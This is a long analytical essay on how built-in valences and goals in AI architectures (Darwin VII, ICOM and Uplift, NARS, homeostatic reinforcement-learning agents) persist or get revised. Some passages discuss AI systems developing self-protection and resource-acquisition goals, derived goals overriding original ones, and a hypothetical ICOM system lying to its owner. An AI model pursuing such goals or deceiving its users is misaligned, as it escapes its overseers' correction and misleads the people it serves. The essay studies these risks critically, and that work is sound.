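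The drift supports a narrower conclusion than Rohde and Di Paolo draw. Their experiment was like removing the foundry robot's reward and letting a frozen critic train it alone. Darwin VII keeps its reward, a taste signal from electrical contacts in its gripper, and a block conducts equally well however the robot approached it. Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge that robot experiments can be rigid enough to fix what a value signal means. Darwin VII's learned visual preferences could drift, but each new taste helps correct them.

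They are right that the value system is rigid in its response to taste, but wrong about its other inputs. They write that a value system is not supposed to adapt, at least not through its own judgment, but the inputs from vision to Darwin VII's value system do adapt that way, as those in the 1994 simulation did. This also weakens the claim about new values. Nobody gave stripes a value in advance, and the robot could have learned to like a different pattern. However, it could not learn to value anything that never occurred together with a taste or with something already valued through taste. For example, if the pen contained a charging dock, the robot would have no reason to value it.

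Their point about intact channels holds up best. If the contacts in the gripper corrode so that every block seems to conduct poorly, striped blocks will taste bad, and the fixed connections will teach the robot to avoid them. Its earlier liking for stripes slows this down but can't prevent it, because the robot has no way to mark a taste reading as false. Complete failure of the contacts would do less damage, because with no taste signal at all the trained robot could still sort blocks by sight.

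Rohde and Di Paolo's other experiments show that looking inside an agent to find its valences can be misleading. In some of their agents, the neuron whose activity seemed to track performance also fed back into the rest of the network, and the agent needed it to find the light. The neuron inverted the signal from the right sensor and passed it to a motor. An observer who recorded that neuron would have seen activity that matched success and might have called it the agent's value system.

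### A primary utility function that cannot fade

A more recent proposal, Wang's (2025) *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the fixed module in a hypothetical agent with two sources of valence. The primary utility function assigns valence to raw sensations, so that a sweet taste counts as good and a sour one as bad. The secondary utility function consists of the valences that learned concepts acquire when they are active at about the same time as a primary sensation. Wang compares the primary function to a faucet and the secondary function to the cup it fills. LeCun similarly separates a hard-wired cost from a trainable critic.

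In Wang's design the primary components "cannot be extinguished", because they anchor the agent's judgment of events that are actually happening. They can be temporarily exhausted. Eating enough removes the pull of food, which keeps the agent from eating without end, but the valence returns with hunger. A learned valence is supposed to fade permanently if its concept keeps becoming active without the sensation that gave it value.

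Wang wants learned dislikes to fade more slowly than learned likes, since an agent that forgets a danger too soon will get hurt again. The design therefore makes painful sensations stronger and longer, so that they fill the cup further.

The equations only partly produce the fading. A unit loses valence only when it passes some to a connected, active unit that has a different amount. Suppose two connected units have valences of 10 and 0, with a diffusion rate of 0.2 and a loss rate of 0.05. After one step they hold 7.5 and 2. After many steps they level off at about 4.06 each, and the leak stops because their valences are equal. The pair keeps 81% of the original valence however often it is active. A learned valence would fade further only if it kept spreading to new neighbours or if a sensation of the opposite sign cancelled it.

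Wang also describes two kinds of built-in valence that aren't permanent. In the first, a designer can give the units in the hidden layers a small positive value as a starting estimate, with no sensation to support it. This draws the agent to activate those units, which Wang likens to curiosity. In the second, evolution can prepare certain concepts, such as faces, to acquire valence quickly, though they start out neutral. These concepts can acquire the wrong valence. For example, Wang suggests that sadism arises when signs of another's distress become linked to pleasure.

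The fixed primary function can also lose its influence without changing. When the agent's total positive valence drops sharply, it enters a state that Wang calls anger, which protects the remaining positive valences. If the anger is strong enough, it weakens the primary function's signals and stops them from changing what the agent has learned.

Wang's only test is a toy simulation with four concepts: food, home, an intruder and pain. Home and food are active together in the first phase, home, intruder and pain in the second, and home and food again in the third. In the third phase, food activates its primary component as it did in the first, but the learned valences do not recover because enough anger remains to block the signal.

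## ICOM, an architecture that starts with fixed emotional associations

The Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM), a design for artificial general intelligence by David Kelley and colleagues, keeps many of its built-in valences in the same memory as everything it learns. Darwin VII and Wang's hypothetical agent instead keep theirs in channels that learning cannot change. In this respect, ICOM resembles the foundry robot, which starts with a few first associations and builds the rest on top of them. Kelley's group predicts that the system can move past its built-in associations, but that this becomes harder the more it has learned.

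Kelley (2016), in *Critical Nature of Emotions in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a thinking machine should have emotions. The argument draws on patients who lost the ability to feel emotion after brain damage, many of them studied by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. One patient drove to the hospital over icy roads, calmly applying the rules for driving on ice while other drivers panicked and skidded. When he then had to choose between two dates for his next appointment, he listed the advantages and disadvantages of each for half an hour, until someone told him which to take. Kelley concludes that emotions assign value in the human mind, and that a machine built to behave like a human mind needs an equivalent. Kelley also holds that ICOM is conscious by design, but that claim does not affect whether its valences can change.

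### How ICOM gives things a valence

ICOM turns each input into "context", a branching map of linked ideas, and tags the ideas with numbers for the eight basic emotions in the psychologist Robert Plutchik's model: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Mixtures of these stand for more complex emotions. The idea *furnace* might carry 0.7 for fear and 0.1 for joy. According to Kelley, the names of ideas are for the programmers. An idea has no meaning for the system beyond its emotional values and its links to other ideas.

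The system also has a "conscious" emotional state, which responds quickly to whatever it is processing, and a "subconscious" one, which changes more slowly and tends toward a set of default emotions. A table of numbers called the emotion matrix sets how strongly each emotion raises or lowers the others. For example, one entry might make sadness fall by half as much as joy rises.

The numbers attached to the system's first ideas are entries in memory, which later entries can outweigh or replace. The matrix and the defaults are part of the process that handles every entry, so they are harder for experience to change. As a simple illustration of a default (not ICOM's code), suppose that at each step the subconscious level of joy moves a tenth of the way toward the conscious level and also a tenth of the way back toward a default of 0.6. If the conscious level stays at 0, the subconscious level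 settles at 0.3. If 0.6 were only a starting value, the subconscious level would fall toward 0. The connections in Darwin VII behave similarly, because they always drift back toward their initial strengths.

### Pattern, paradox and guilt

Kelley's group calls its presets biases, and *Biasing in an Independent Core Observer Model Artificial General Intelligence Cognitive Architecture* (2020) describes several layers of them. The designers impose a Western model of the emotions and a hierarchy of needs. At the highest level they add Sapient and Sentient Intelligence Value Argument (SSIVA) theory, a moral theory that bases a being's moral worth on its intelligence and self-awareness. They also preset the emotional valence of some very general concepts. Recognizing a pattern triggers joy, and meeting a paradox triggers discomfort, which the designers intend to support guilt about lying.

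Discomfort at paradox might grow into guilt. If the system tells its owner that the furnace is off while its memory holds that the furnace is on, two contradictory ideas are active at once, and the contradiction causes discomfort. Some of that discomfort attaches to the act of lying. After enough lies, the system would dislike the prospect of lying, although nobody entered a value for lying. The guilt would be an acquired valence built on an innate dislike of paradox.

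The guilt could weaken in several ways. If pleasing the owner with a lie brings enough joy, the system may override the discomfort and lie anyway. Or it may learn that a polite fiction doesn't contradict anything, because neither speaker nor listener takes it as a report of fact. The system would then stop associating such fictions with paradox and tell them freely, while still disliking paradox as much as before.

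Revision would take something like a year of logic puzzles in which every apparent contradiction resolved into a satisfying pattern, until the concept of paradox carried more joy than discomfort. Even then the system might still feel guilty about lying, because lying would by then have its own discomfort, like the tone in Rescorla's experiment.

Designers can also add valences by training. Kelley describes biasing an ICOM system toward a job by pairing certain inputs with pleasure, limiting its actions to those the job allows, and letting it try combinations of those actions. This is ordinary conditioning, so the valences are acquired, even though the designers chose them. Kelley adds that a system that keeps its memories may develop its own personality during such training.

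### The isolation study

Kelley's team found that ICOM's presets could produce a valence nobody had planned. The team ran isolation studies to see how the system behaved under what Kelley calls traumatic input. The first used the third series of ICOM's core, which drew its emotions from a more elaborate model, the Willcox feelings wheel. The researchers fed the system input, cut the input off for a time, and then gave it input that it would perceive as pain. The conscious state reacted as they expected, but the subconscious state seemed to enjoy the pain.

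The team spent six weeks working through the mathematics of the experiment by hand and consulted outside psychologists. They concluded that the system preferred painful input to none. Since the team looked for the cause in the model's equations, the preference probably came from the design rather than from learning.

A fast state and a slow state can produce this effect even if pain stays bad throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that long isolation lowers the subconscious state to −0.8 on a scale from bad to good, and that pain has a value of −0.3. The fast conscious state goes almost at once to −0.3. The slow subconscious state moves a tenth of the way there, from −0.8 to −0.75. An observer watching for changes sees this rise as pleasure, although both states are still negative. If Kelley's team saw something like this, the pain had brought relief from something worse, and its innate valence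 had not changed.

The team repeated the study on the fourth series, which uses Plutchik's emotions. It ran 3.15 million cycles in 40 experiments, an average of about 79,000 each. Twenty experiments were controls with random input, ten combined random input with isolation, and ten combined sensory input with isolation. Kelley reports that the system responded much as the third series had, but gives no figures for the size of the effect or how much it varied between runs. Kelley and Waser (2017) published the work as *Human-like Emotional Responses in a Simplified Independent Core Observer Model System*.

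These data can support the modest conclusion that in ICOM the response to a bad input depends on what came before it. They are much weaker evidence that isolation caused the apparent enjoyment of pain, because Kelley lists no group that received the same pain without being isolated first. The study also provides no evidence on whether the system can outgrow a preset association, because the team did not measure any association before and after learning, or compare a small memory with a large one.

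Kelley valued the study mainly as a tool for adjusting the emotion matrix. Kelley writes that the system can become unstable or "mentally ill" by human standards if the matrix's numbers are far enough off, and that the study helped bring the system's responses within human norms. However, a separate study comparing how humans and ICOM rate simple English was still to come. The engineers revised the innate valences through these adjustments, without any learning by the system.

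### The claim about growth

*Biasing in an Independent Core Observer Model* states that the system can evolve past its biases, but that this gets harder as its context, the whole web of ideas it has stored, grows larger and more complex. If this is right, designers have to catch a bad preset early, and a good preset becomes less likely to be lost as the system grows. NARS, a reasoning system whose derived goals can detach from the original ones, gives reason to expect the opposite, that an agent's first goals have less influence as it grows.

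"Evolve past" could mean either overriding the initial emotional associations or revising them. The claim is most interesting if it means revising them, and a small model can test whether growth alone would make revision harder. This illustrative model does not reproduce ICOM's code.

Let a concept's valence be the average of its links to other ideas. The designer gives *pattern* one innate link with a value of +1. The system then works as a night guard, where most of the patterns it notices on its cameras turn out to be false alarms, and each false alarm adds a link with a value of −0.5. After n false alarms the valence is

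(1 − 0.5n) ÷ (n + 1)

The average is +0.25 after one false alarm, 0 after two, and about −0.49 after a hundred, when the designer's link is one of 101. When new links come from independent experience, adding more of them weakens the preset, the opposite of what Kelley's group expects.

Now suppose that half of the new links copy the designer's +1 and only half record what happened. Perhaps the system files many new patterns under *pattern* before it has found out whether they are false alarms, and gives them that concept's original value. The new links then average +0.25, and the valence after n of them is about

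(1 + 0.25n) ÷ (n + 1)

The valence falls toward +0.25 but never below it, so the guard keeps a mild liking for patterns however many false alarms occur. If more than a third of the new links copy the +1, the liking lasts forever. If fewer do, the valence eventually reaches zero, on average after five links when a fifth copy it and after 20 when three tenths do.

The designers say that the system can evolve past its biases but that this gets harder, which falls between these results. A third version of the model comes closer to that claim. Each new link blends the experience, valued at −0.5, with the concept's current valence rather than its original one. With an equal blend, the liking turns into a dislike at the eleventh link instead of reaching zero at the second. If each link is nine tenths current valence and one tenth experience, the reversal takes about 87,000 links. The preset liking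 is always reversed eventually, but this may take longer than any job the system is likely to have.

A large memory can also resist change when no link copies another, as the plain-average critic did after its thousand bad furnace trips. In that case, if the guard's first hundred links are all worth +1, 99 of them record experiences that agreed with the designer. The system is slow to give up what it has learned, so if its early experiences had been negative, it would have been just as slow to give up a dislike of patterns, despite the designer's +1. Growth entrenches the innate valence itself only if new associations inherit old valences.

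The averaging model also gives each concept one overall valence, which may be too simple for ICOM. *The Complex Chaos of Cognitive Biases and Emotional Observers* (Atreides, 2023) describes a later version in which ideas have many "surfaces" where they connect to other ideas, and each surface has its own emotional values. Many ideas had ten or more surfaces, and some had over 1,500. A bad experience with patterns on security cameras might change the values on one surface and leave patterns in music as pleasant as before. Revision could therefore get harder as ideas gain surfaces, as well as when the system has had more experiences.

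### Uplift, a system that grew

Kelley's collaborator Kyrtin Atreides reports on Uplift, a seventh-generation ICOM system that their research group, AGI Laboratory, ran from mid-2019 to January 2022. It is the largest ICOM system whose growth the group has described. Uplift started with less than a gigabyte of seed material, which was over 99% text and already had emotional values. Its memory grew to more than 1.6 terabytes in under 1,000 growth cycles.

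If the values in those new memories had all come from independent experience, the seed would make up less than a tenth of a percent of the total, and its influence should have become very small. But Atreides writes that the seed made it possible for the system to generate emotional values for new material, so new values inherit something from the seed by design. A mood can also carry over from one thought to an unrelated one, which gives old valences another way into new memories. Uplift also stored the scenarios it imagined in the same memory as its reading and emails, and these scenarios add links without any outside event that could contradict the system's existing opinions.

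It is unclear from these facts how much of a new value comes from the seed and how much from the event, the proportion that decided the outcome in the toy model. Atreides calls the seed values "only starting points, not ground truths", which suggests that the seed's share is modest. However, Uplift could hold at most 64 gigabytes in working memory at once, which was enough for everything it knew at the beginning but only about 4% of it at the end. By then, it would have needed at least 25 cycles to look at each of its memories once. If it had absorbed a bad preset into many of them, finding and correcting all the copies would have become slower as it grew.

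Atreides also says that humans have no hard-coded rules and that a humanlike system can't have them either, since Uplift's goals and interests could change from one step to the next. That holds for the goals, but the emotion matrices still governed how one emotion affected another. Atreides writes that changing goals could alter those interactions "in effect", which describes an override. The system would come to care about different things, but a matrix entry that makes joy reduce sadness would stay the same.

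Atreides reports that Uplift developed "a degree of emotional control", which its designers had not explicitly planned. This is the nearest thing to evidence that Uplift outgrew a preset. Atreides says the team saw this control while Uplift researched a small country and wrote a 13-page policy report for it, but gives no measure of it. Emotional control usually means acting well despite an emotion, so even a careful measurement would more likely show Uplift overriding a preset than revising it.

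A second observation about the moral preset comes from February 2021, when Atreides asked Uplift whether it would choose human extinction or the killing of millions of people to prevent it. For this question, Atreides bypassed the module that normally gathered people's contributions for the system. Uplift's entire answer was "no Kobayashi maru" and "save the millions". The Kobayashi Maru is a test in *Star Trek* that no cadet can win by the rules, and Atreides reads the answer as a refusal to accept that there were only two options.

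In Atreides's reconstruction, Uplift consulted SSIVA theory both as part of its own motivation and as a view that Kelley personally holds. If so, the moral preset was still influencing Uplift about a year and a half into the project. Uplift could also treat the theory as one person's opinion, which might be a first step toward giving it up. But Uplift's six-word answer is too short to show which considerations produced it, and Atreides compares it with replies from GPT-4 and people, not with what a younger or differently seeded Uplift would have said. The comparisons are also generous to Uplift, which Atreides ranks, as of November 2023, as the most advanced AI system by a very wide margin, based on the policy report.

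Even a clear change in one of Uplift's presets would be hard to attribute to its own learning, because people contributed to its thinking through the module. Atreides proposes this kind of group thinking as a way to weaken a system's biases. Several systems, each with the presets of a different culture or philosophy, would pool their judgments, weighted by the number of people each represents. If systems with weights of 50%, 40% and 10% valued an option at +1, −0.5 and −1, their combined value would be +0.2. The group could moderate its biases, except those every member shares, without any member revising its own. That would be useful if individual systems do become harder to change as they grow.

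Neither Atreides nor AGI Laboratory reports how the strength of any preset changed with the size of Uplift's memory, so the growth claim remains untested. The laboratory has since begun rebuilding the system under the name Norn, with memory and processing power that can expand as needed, so the claim would have to hold over a wider range of memory sizes.

A test using four copies of Uplift would cost under $9,600 for a year of cloud computing, since Atreides puts the cost of running one at less than $200 a month. Engineers could start two copies with joy attached to *pattern* and two with discomfort, give all four the same reading, and save each copy's memory when it reaches one gigabyte, ten, a hundred and a thousand. They would then expose each saved version to the same run of experiences that contradict its preset and count how many it takes to reverse the value. If Kelley's group is right,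 the count should rise with memory size. Four copies might be too few, since Atreides describes ICOM as a chaotic system, in which small early differences can lead to very different results.

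## NARS, where derived goals detach from the original ones

Kelley's group predicts that ICOM's built-in associations get harder to outgrow as its memory fills. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, expects something close to the opposite from the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a general-purpose reasoning program Wang has developed since the 1990s. People give a NARS its first goals, the system derives more goals from them, and in time the derived goals can influence its behavior more than the original ones.

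NARS is "non-axiomatic" because new evidence can change any belief it holds. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, define intelligence as the ability to adapt while short of knowledge and resources. NARS has fixed memory and processing power, new problems can arrive at any moment, and it must accept any content that its formal language can express. It therefore acts on the knowledge it has had time to consult, and it deletes the lowest-ranked items in its memory.

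### How a goal gets its strength

A goal in NARS is a statement that the system tries to make true, such as "the door is open". According to *The self-organization of goals*, a section of Pei Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a goal is original if someone builds it into the system or gives it to the system, and derived if the system produces it from other goals. The innate drives of animals are therefore original goals, but so is an order that a user types in after the system has run for three years. Original goals thus include more than built-in likes and dislikes.

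Each event has a desire-value, a pair of numbers that summarizes the evidence that the event would help bring about what the system wants overall. If w is the total evidence and w⁺ the part in favour, then

f = w⁺ ÷ w

c = w ÷ (w + 1)

The frequency f is the favourable share of the evidence, and the confidence c approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. NARS measures its beliefs in the same way. Suppose an engineer gives the foundry robot the goal of staying out of the heat, with f = 1 and c = 0.9. This is equivalent to 9 units of evidence, all in favour, since 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9.

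If the system has a goal C and believes that A leads to C, it derives A as a new goal. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, obtains the new goal's frequency by multiplying the frequencies of the original goal and the belief, and its confidence by multiplying both frequencies and both confidences. A newly derived goal is therefore always weaker than the goal it came from. In one of Xu's test runs, the system learns that pressing a button while a light is on brings food. A desire for food with a confidence of 0.9 then gives a desire for the sequence "light, then press" with a confidence of 0.89. Once the system sees the light, it derives a desire to press with a confidence of 0.80. The evidence falls from 9 units for the desire for food to about 8 for the sequence and 4 for pressing.

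NARS does not act on a derived goal immediately, because the action might ruin something more important. According to *NARS as an AGI*, Pei Wang's lecture notes, each incoming goal first adjusts the desire-value of its event, whether a user supplied the goal or the system derived it. A decision rule then determines whether the system pursues the event.

### Outvoting an original goal

When two desires for the same event rest on separate evidence, NARS adds the evidence together. Suppose the robot gathers 10 units of evidence against its goal of staying out of the heat. Then w⁺ stays at 9 while w rises to 19, so f falls from 1 to about 0.47 and c rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The robot is now almost indifferent to heat, and its confidence in this new attitude is higher than its confidence in the original dislike.

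The contrary evidence comes from other goals. Suppose the robot also wants to deliver castings, with f = 1 and c = 0.9, and believes equally firmly that staying out of the heat prevents deliveries. By Xu's formula, it derives a reason against staying out with a confidence of 0.81, or about 4.3 units, which is too little to outweigh the dislike. Two such goals contribute 8.5 units, just short of the 9 they need. Three goals, such as delivering castings, clearing slag and reading the furnace gauges, contribute 12.8 and bring f down to 0.41.

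The engineer can make the dislike harder to reverse by giving it a higher confidence. A confidence of 0.99 represents 99 units of evidence, and 0.999 represents 999. A confidence of exactly 1 would take an infinite amount of evidence, so enough contrary evidence can reverse any desire, and NARS has no counterpart to the household AI that gives "pet" a probability of zero.

This is closer to revision than to override, because the pooled value stays at 0.41 until new evidence arrives, even if the owner cancels all three jobs. Unlike the −20 in a critic, though, the engineer's original entry doesn't disappear at once. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020), a report on an open-source version of NARS, describes a system that keeps the original entries beside the pooled one. The entries compete whenever the system consults that desire. Each table of entries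 has a fixed size, so the original may eventually drop out.

The same design includes four built-in evaluations that work, in a sense, as "innate goals". Satisfaction measures how well the current situation meets the system's desires, and well-being measures how well its body works. The system tries to keep both at 1. Alertness measures how much knowledge the system lacks, and busyness measures how short of time it is. The system tries to keep these two near 0.5. It can also acquire likes from these signals. In the 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues describe a NARS that comes to like objects that regularly appear when satisfaction is high.

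This resembles the taste signal in Darwin VII, except that satisfaction depends on the NARS's current goals, whereas a block's conductivity does not depend on what Darwin VII has learned. If the goals drift, satisfaction drifts with them and teaches the system to like whatever serves the new goals. Well-being is tied more firmly to the body, but Wang and colleagues give none of the four the status of a "supergoal", so the system's other goals can outweigh any of them.

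### When a means becomes an end

Pei Wang uses the term "goal alienation" for cases where a derived goal persists after it has stopped serving the goal it came from, or even defeats that goal. NARS allows this because it processes a derived goal independently of its parent, whereas an ordinary program runs a subroutine only as part of the routine that called it.

Suppose the engineer gives the foundry robot three original goals of 9 units each: keep the battery working, avoid forklifts and keep the camera clean. The furnace hall is hot, busy and dusty, so each goal gives the robot a reason to stay out, worth about 4.3 units. Together these reasons total 12.8 units, more than any one of the original goals. The owner then insulates the battery, reroutes the forklifts, filters the air and moves the only charger into the hall. The robot learns of all these changes, which would remove its reasons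 for staying out if it had kept the links between its goals. Because it hasn't, the goal of staying out keeps its 12.8 units.

The owner tells the robot again to keep the battery working, which counts as new evidence. This time the goal gives the robot a reason to enter the hall, adding 4.3 units of evidence against staying out. The frequency falls only to 0.75, so the robot stays in the corridor until its battery is flat. A third such reminder would make the evidence equal on both sides, and a fourth would send the robot in. Forgetting might also solve the problem, since a goal that receives no new support loses priority and the system may delete it, but the system can forget its original goals too.

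Pei Wang argues that keeping derived goals linked to their parents would take too much memory and processing, and would often be a mistake. A system with limited resources can't record every derivation and check the records each time it acts. If it dropped a derived goal along with the parent, it might lose one that still serves other goals, or that would serve the parent again later. It could derive only goals that it can prove consistent with the original ones, but Wang thinks this would make it a conventional computer that does literally what its users ask. *The self-organization of goals* also argues that alienation is the source of much that people admire in one another, such as enjoying music or pursuing a science for its own sake.

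These arguments rule out a complete record but not a partial one. NARS already has to track the evidence behind each desire, because it may combine two desires only if their evidence is separate. It also senses which task it derived from which, and according to the 2018 paper it can use this later to explain where a conclusion came from. An engineer could have the robot recheck the reasons for its 20 strongest derived goals every night. That would have got it to the charger without making it work like a conventional computer.

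### Allport's sailor and Allport's rats

Pei Wang took the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) opposed theories that traced every adult motive to a few instincts. A sailor may first love the sea because it provides a living, but the love can remain after the sailor has become a rich banker. Allport called the remaining bond between such a motive and its origin "historical, not functional". A motive can even defeat the end it first served, as when a businessman who has long been financially secure keeps carrying out his plans until he ruins his health, and sometimes until he is poor again.

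Allport also cited experiments on rats. The psychologist W. C. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats scratched to remove it. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats still scratched far more than untreated ones. Allport noted that Olson did not report whether the scratching was permanent. In another experiment, rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short one. These results show that a habit can outlast its cause, but not that the rats had come to want the long route. The study in which rats pressed a lever to see a cue, after the sugar water paired with it had become associated with sickness, is better evidence that a means had acquired a value of its own.

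The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea. If practised skills become motives, he argued, walking and dressing should become ever stronger motives, and they don't. Allport accepted this and narrowed the claim. In his revised view, a skill supplies its own drive only while a person is still perfecting it, whereas interests such as art or science last because nobody ever completes them. NARS does something roughly similar, lowering a task's priority the more fully the system has already achieved it.

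### Education instead of design

If derived goals can come to dominate, a designer can't make a system safe just by choosing its original goals well. Pei Wang therefore gives the system's experience at least as much weight as its original goals. Even an alienated goal comes from a parent goal and a belief, and the system's beliefs come from its experience.

The researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would develop the goals of protecting itself and acquiring resources, whatever goals it started with. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Pei Wang agrees that such goals are very likely but denies that a system must pursue them at all costs. He argues that people have dangerous goals too, and that the remedy is to keep those goals from becoming dominant.

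The pooling rule makes this remedy harder to apply. Resources help with nearly everything, so many original goals would add support to a desire for them. If 20 original goals each contributed about 4.3 units, the desire for resources would have about 85 units of support, while each of the goals it was supposed to serve would have 9. A NARS would need another safeguard to limit such a goal.

*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) records a debate on the matter, held by letter in April 2012, in which neither persuaded the other. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety, wanted safety research to move ahead of research on making AI more capable. Pei Wang replied that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design", just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never commit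 crimes. People would learn how to educate such systems mostly by working with "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser agreed that experience would change an AGI's instrumental goals, which are means to other goals, but expected the AGI to protect its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake.

Some readers objected that Pei Wang blurs instrumental and final goals. His distinction between original and derived goals concerns where a goal came from, while Muehlhauser's distinction between instrumental and final goals concerns what it is for, so a derived goal can also be final. Once the foundry robot's reasons for avoiding the hall are gone, avoiding it serves no other goal. The derived goal has in practice become a final one, though no designer chose it. Goal alienation therefore explains how instrumental goals turn into final ones, which Muehlhauser's reply does not address.

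The objection does weaken one of Pei Wang's arguments. Pei Wang repeatedly points out that an adaptive system's active goals keep changing, but so do those of an agent whose final goals never change. A robot whose only final goal is to deliver castings will go to the furnace in the morning and the loading bay in the afternoon. The stronger argument is that NARS protects no goal, so any goal can lose out to others. But this is a feature of NARS's design. To extend the argument to every AGI, Pei Wang would have to show that a system with limited resources can't keep even a short list of protected goals and check its plans against them. The uncertainty Pei Wang stresses shows only that such checks would sometimes fail.

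Education has its own difficulties. One reader remarked that people are terrible at educating children, and that an AGI would lack the drives and physical limits that make most people fairly predictable. Another answered that developers, unlike parents, could monitor an AGI's thoughts, raise it in a controlled virtual environment and copy the AGIs that turn out well. NARS would suit this approach because its desire-values are numbers that an engineer can read. Pei Wang concedes that full control over a system's experience is practically impossible and that education can't guarantee safety.

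Early education would have lasting effects in NARS, because each desire gets harder to shift as its evidence grows, as the plain-average critic's estimate does. Meanwhile, the number of derived goals keeps rising, so the original goals make up a shrinking share of the system's goals.

### What running systems have shown

Recent experiments with NARS have mostly tested beliefs. Johansson ran OpenNARS for Applications, a version built for practical use, on three tasks from operant psychology, the study of how animals learn from the consequences of their actions. One task changes which response leads to which result, so to succeed the system has to revise its belief about what works while its goal stays the same. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses the same program to check a set of reasoning problems, and keeps a problem only if the program's answer matches the known one.

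Xu's work comes closer to the question of built-in dislikes. NARS programmers had usually written "avoid hurt" as the goal "not hurt", and Xu shows that this can lead a system to do things that hurt it. Suppose a system has learned that pressing a button while a light is on leads to hurt 70% of the time, but that pressing in general is followed by no hurt 90% of the time. The system then derives a desire to press as a means to "not hurt". This desire is stronger than its reason not to press under the light (0.9 against 0.7), so it may press even when the light is on. A goal derived from the dislike can therefore defeat it without a long history of drift.

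Xu fixes this with an "anti-goal", which marks an event as something to avoid and makes the system avoid whatever causes it. Xu tested this in four short runs of 160 cycles. In the first 80 cycles the system pressed or didn't press at random, and afterwards it acted on the goals it derived. In the run where pressing under the light caused hurt, the system lost points during the random phase and then stopped pressing. In another run, where pressing prevented hurt, it learned to press.

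In the run where the system stopped pressing the button, it fell into the avoidance trap, because it would not have found out if the button had later become harmless. Xu supplied the desire for food and the aversion to hurt as inputs and did not test whether experience could change them. Xu leaves to future work how a NARS acquires its motivations and how experience revises them.

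## Simulated agents with hunger-like drives

In NARS, enough contrary evidence can override any desire, but hunger is harder to unlearn. An animal that has eaten every day for ten years still gets hungry, and food that repelled it after a feast attracts it again the next morning. Designers of simulated agents imitate this with a homeostatic drive, named after homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within narrow limits. The agent has an internal level and a target, and it earns reward for bringing the level closer to the target.

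Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put this into a formula:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are internal levels, the starred numbers are their targets, and n and m set the shape of the curve. D is the drive, which is zero when every level is on target.

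Suppose an agent has an energy target of 10, with n = 4 and m = 2. If energy is its only need, its drive is the square of the shortfall. At an energy of 4 the drive is 36. A meal that adds 2 units lowers the drive to 16, for a reward of 20. At an energy of 8 the same meal earns only 4. At 10 it earns nothing if the agent can't store more than 10 units. If the agent can, the meal raises its energy to 12 and earns −4. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that food becomes punishing in this way once the agent is at or past its target. The reward also depends on other needs. If the agent at an energy of 4 is also 6 units short of water, the meal earns about 11.5 instead of 20.

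A simulated agent with a hunger-like drive may refuse food at noon and take it at six without having learned anything in between. The innate rule that gives food its valence stays the same throughout. An engineer could rule out a learned change by feeding the agent and watching it refuse food again.

A drive resembles the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues, because the agent regains on the way back to the target what it lost on the way out. The discount factor γ makes the difference. Writing D′ for the drive after a step, the reward splits into two parts:

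D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The part in the first bracket is a shaping reward with potential −D, which does not change the best policy. The rest is a penalty on every step for whatever need remains. With γ = 0.99 and a drive of 36, the penalty is 0.36 per step for as long as the agent stays that hungry. Experience can therefore remove the effect of a shaping reward but not that of hunger. Keramati and Gutkin proved that when an agent discounts future rewards, maximizing this reward also minimizes its total discounted drive. Without discounting, the penalty disappears and the agent has no reason to eat today rather than next week.

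### Learning around a fixed drive

An agent with a fixed drive still has to learn what will satisfy it. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, just after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared because the animals learned to warm up when the cue came. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with a temperature drive learned the same response, though its target temperature never changed. Warming up from a normal temperature moves the agent away from its target and would ordinarily reduce its reward, but here it offset a larger drop that the cue predicted.

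*Hedonic Value* (Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, 2013) studied an agent with drives for hunger, fatigue and curiosity, which it could relieve by eating, resting in a shelter and interacting with objects. The agent wandered at random until it met an object, then chose one of these three behaviours. Alongside its critic, the agent had an actor that learned which behaviour to prefer. The agent followed that preference in 80% of its choices and chose at random in the rest.

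The reward was the drop in need divided by the need that remained. If hunger is the only need, going from 0.9 to 0.8 earns 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1, which is eight times as much. This is the reverse of Keramati and Gutkin's curve, and it seems to conflict with the observation that inspired Cos and colleagues, that laboratory animals value food less as they fill up. The formula also gives a larger reward where objects are rare. The researchers entered the rate of encounters by hand, so that part of the reward changed with the surroundings without any learning.

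Cos and colleagues ran the agent 20 times in each of three simulated worlds. Every object served every need in the ideal world, objects served some needs but not others in the abundant world, and each object served only one need in the scarce world. After learning, the agent took an average of 11 behaviours to get from a deprived state to a satisfied one in the ideal world, 18 in the abundant one and 26 in the scarce one. The share of its choices that matched its most urgent need rose from about 20% to 72% in the ideal world and reached about 65% in the abundant one. In the scarce world, the agent mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed.

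The scarce-world agent rested while it was starving because it had learned that passing up a shelter was wasteful when the next object might be a long way off. Learning had changed its preferences among behaviours but not the rule that turned relief into reward, so its resting did not mean that hunger had come to matter less to it.

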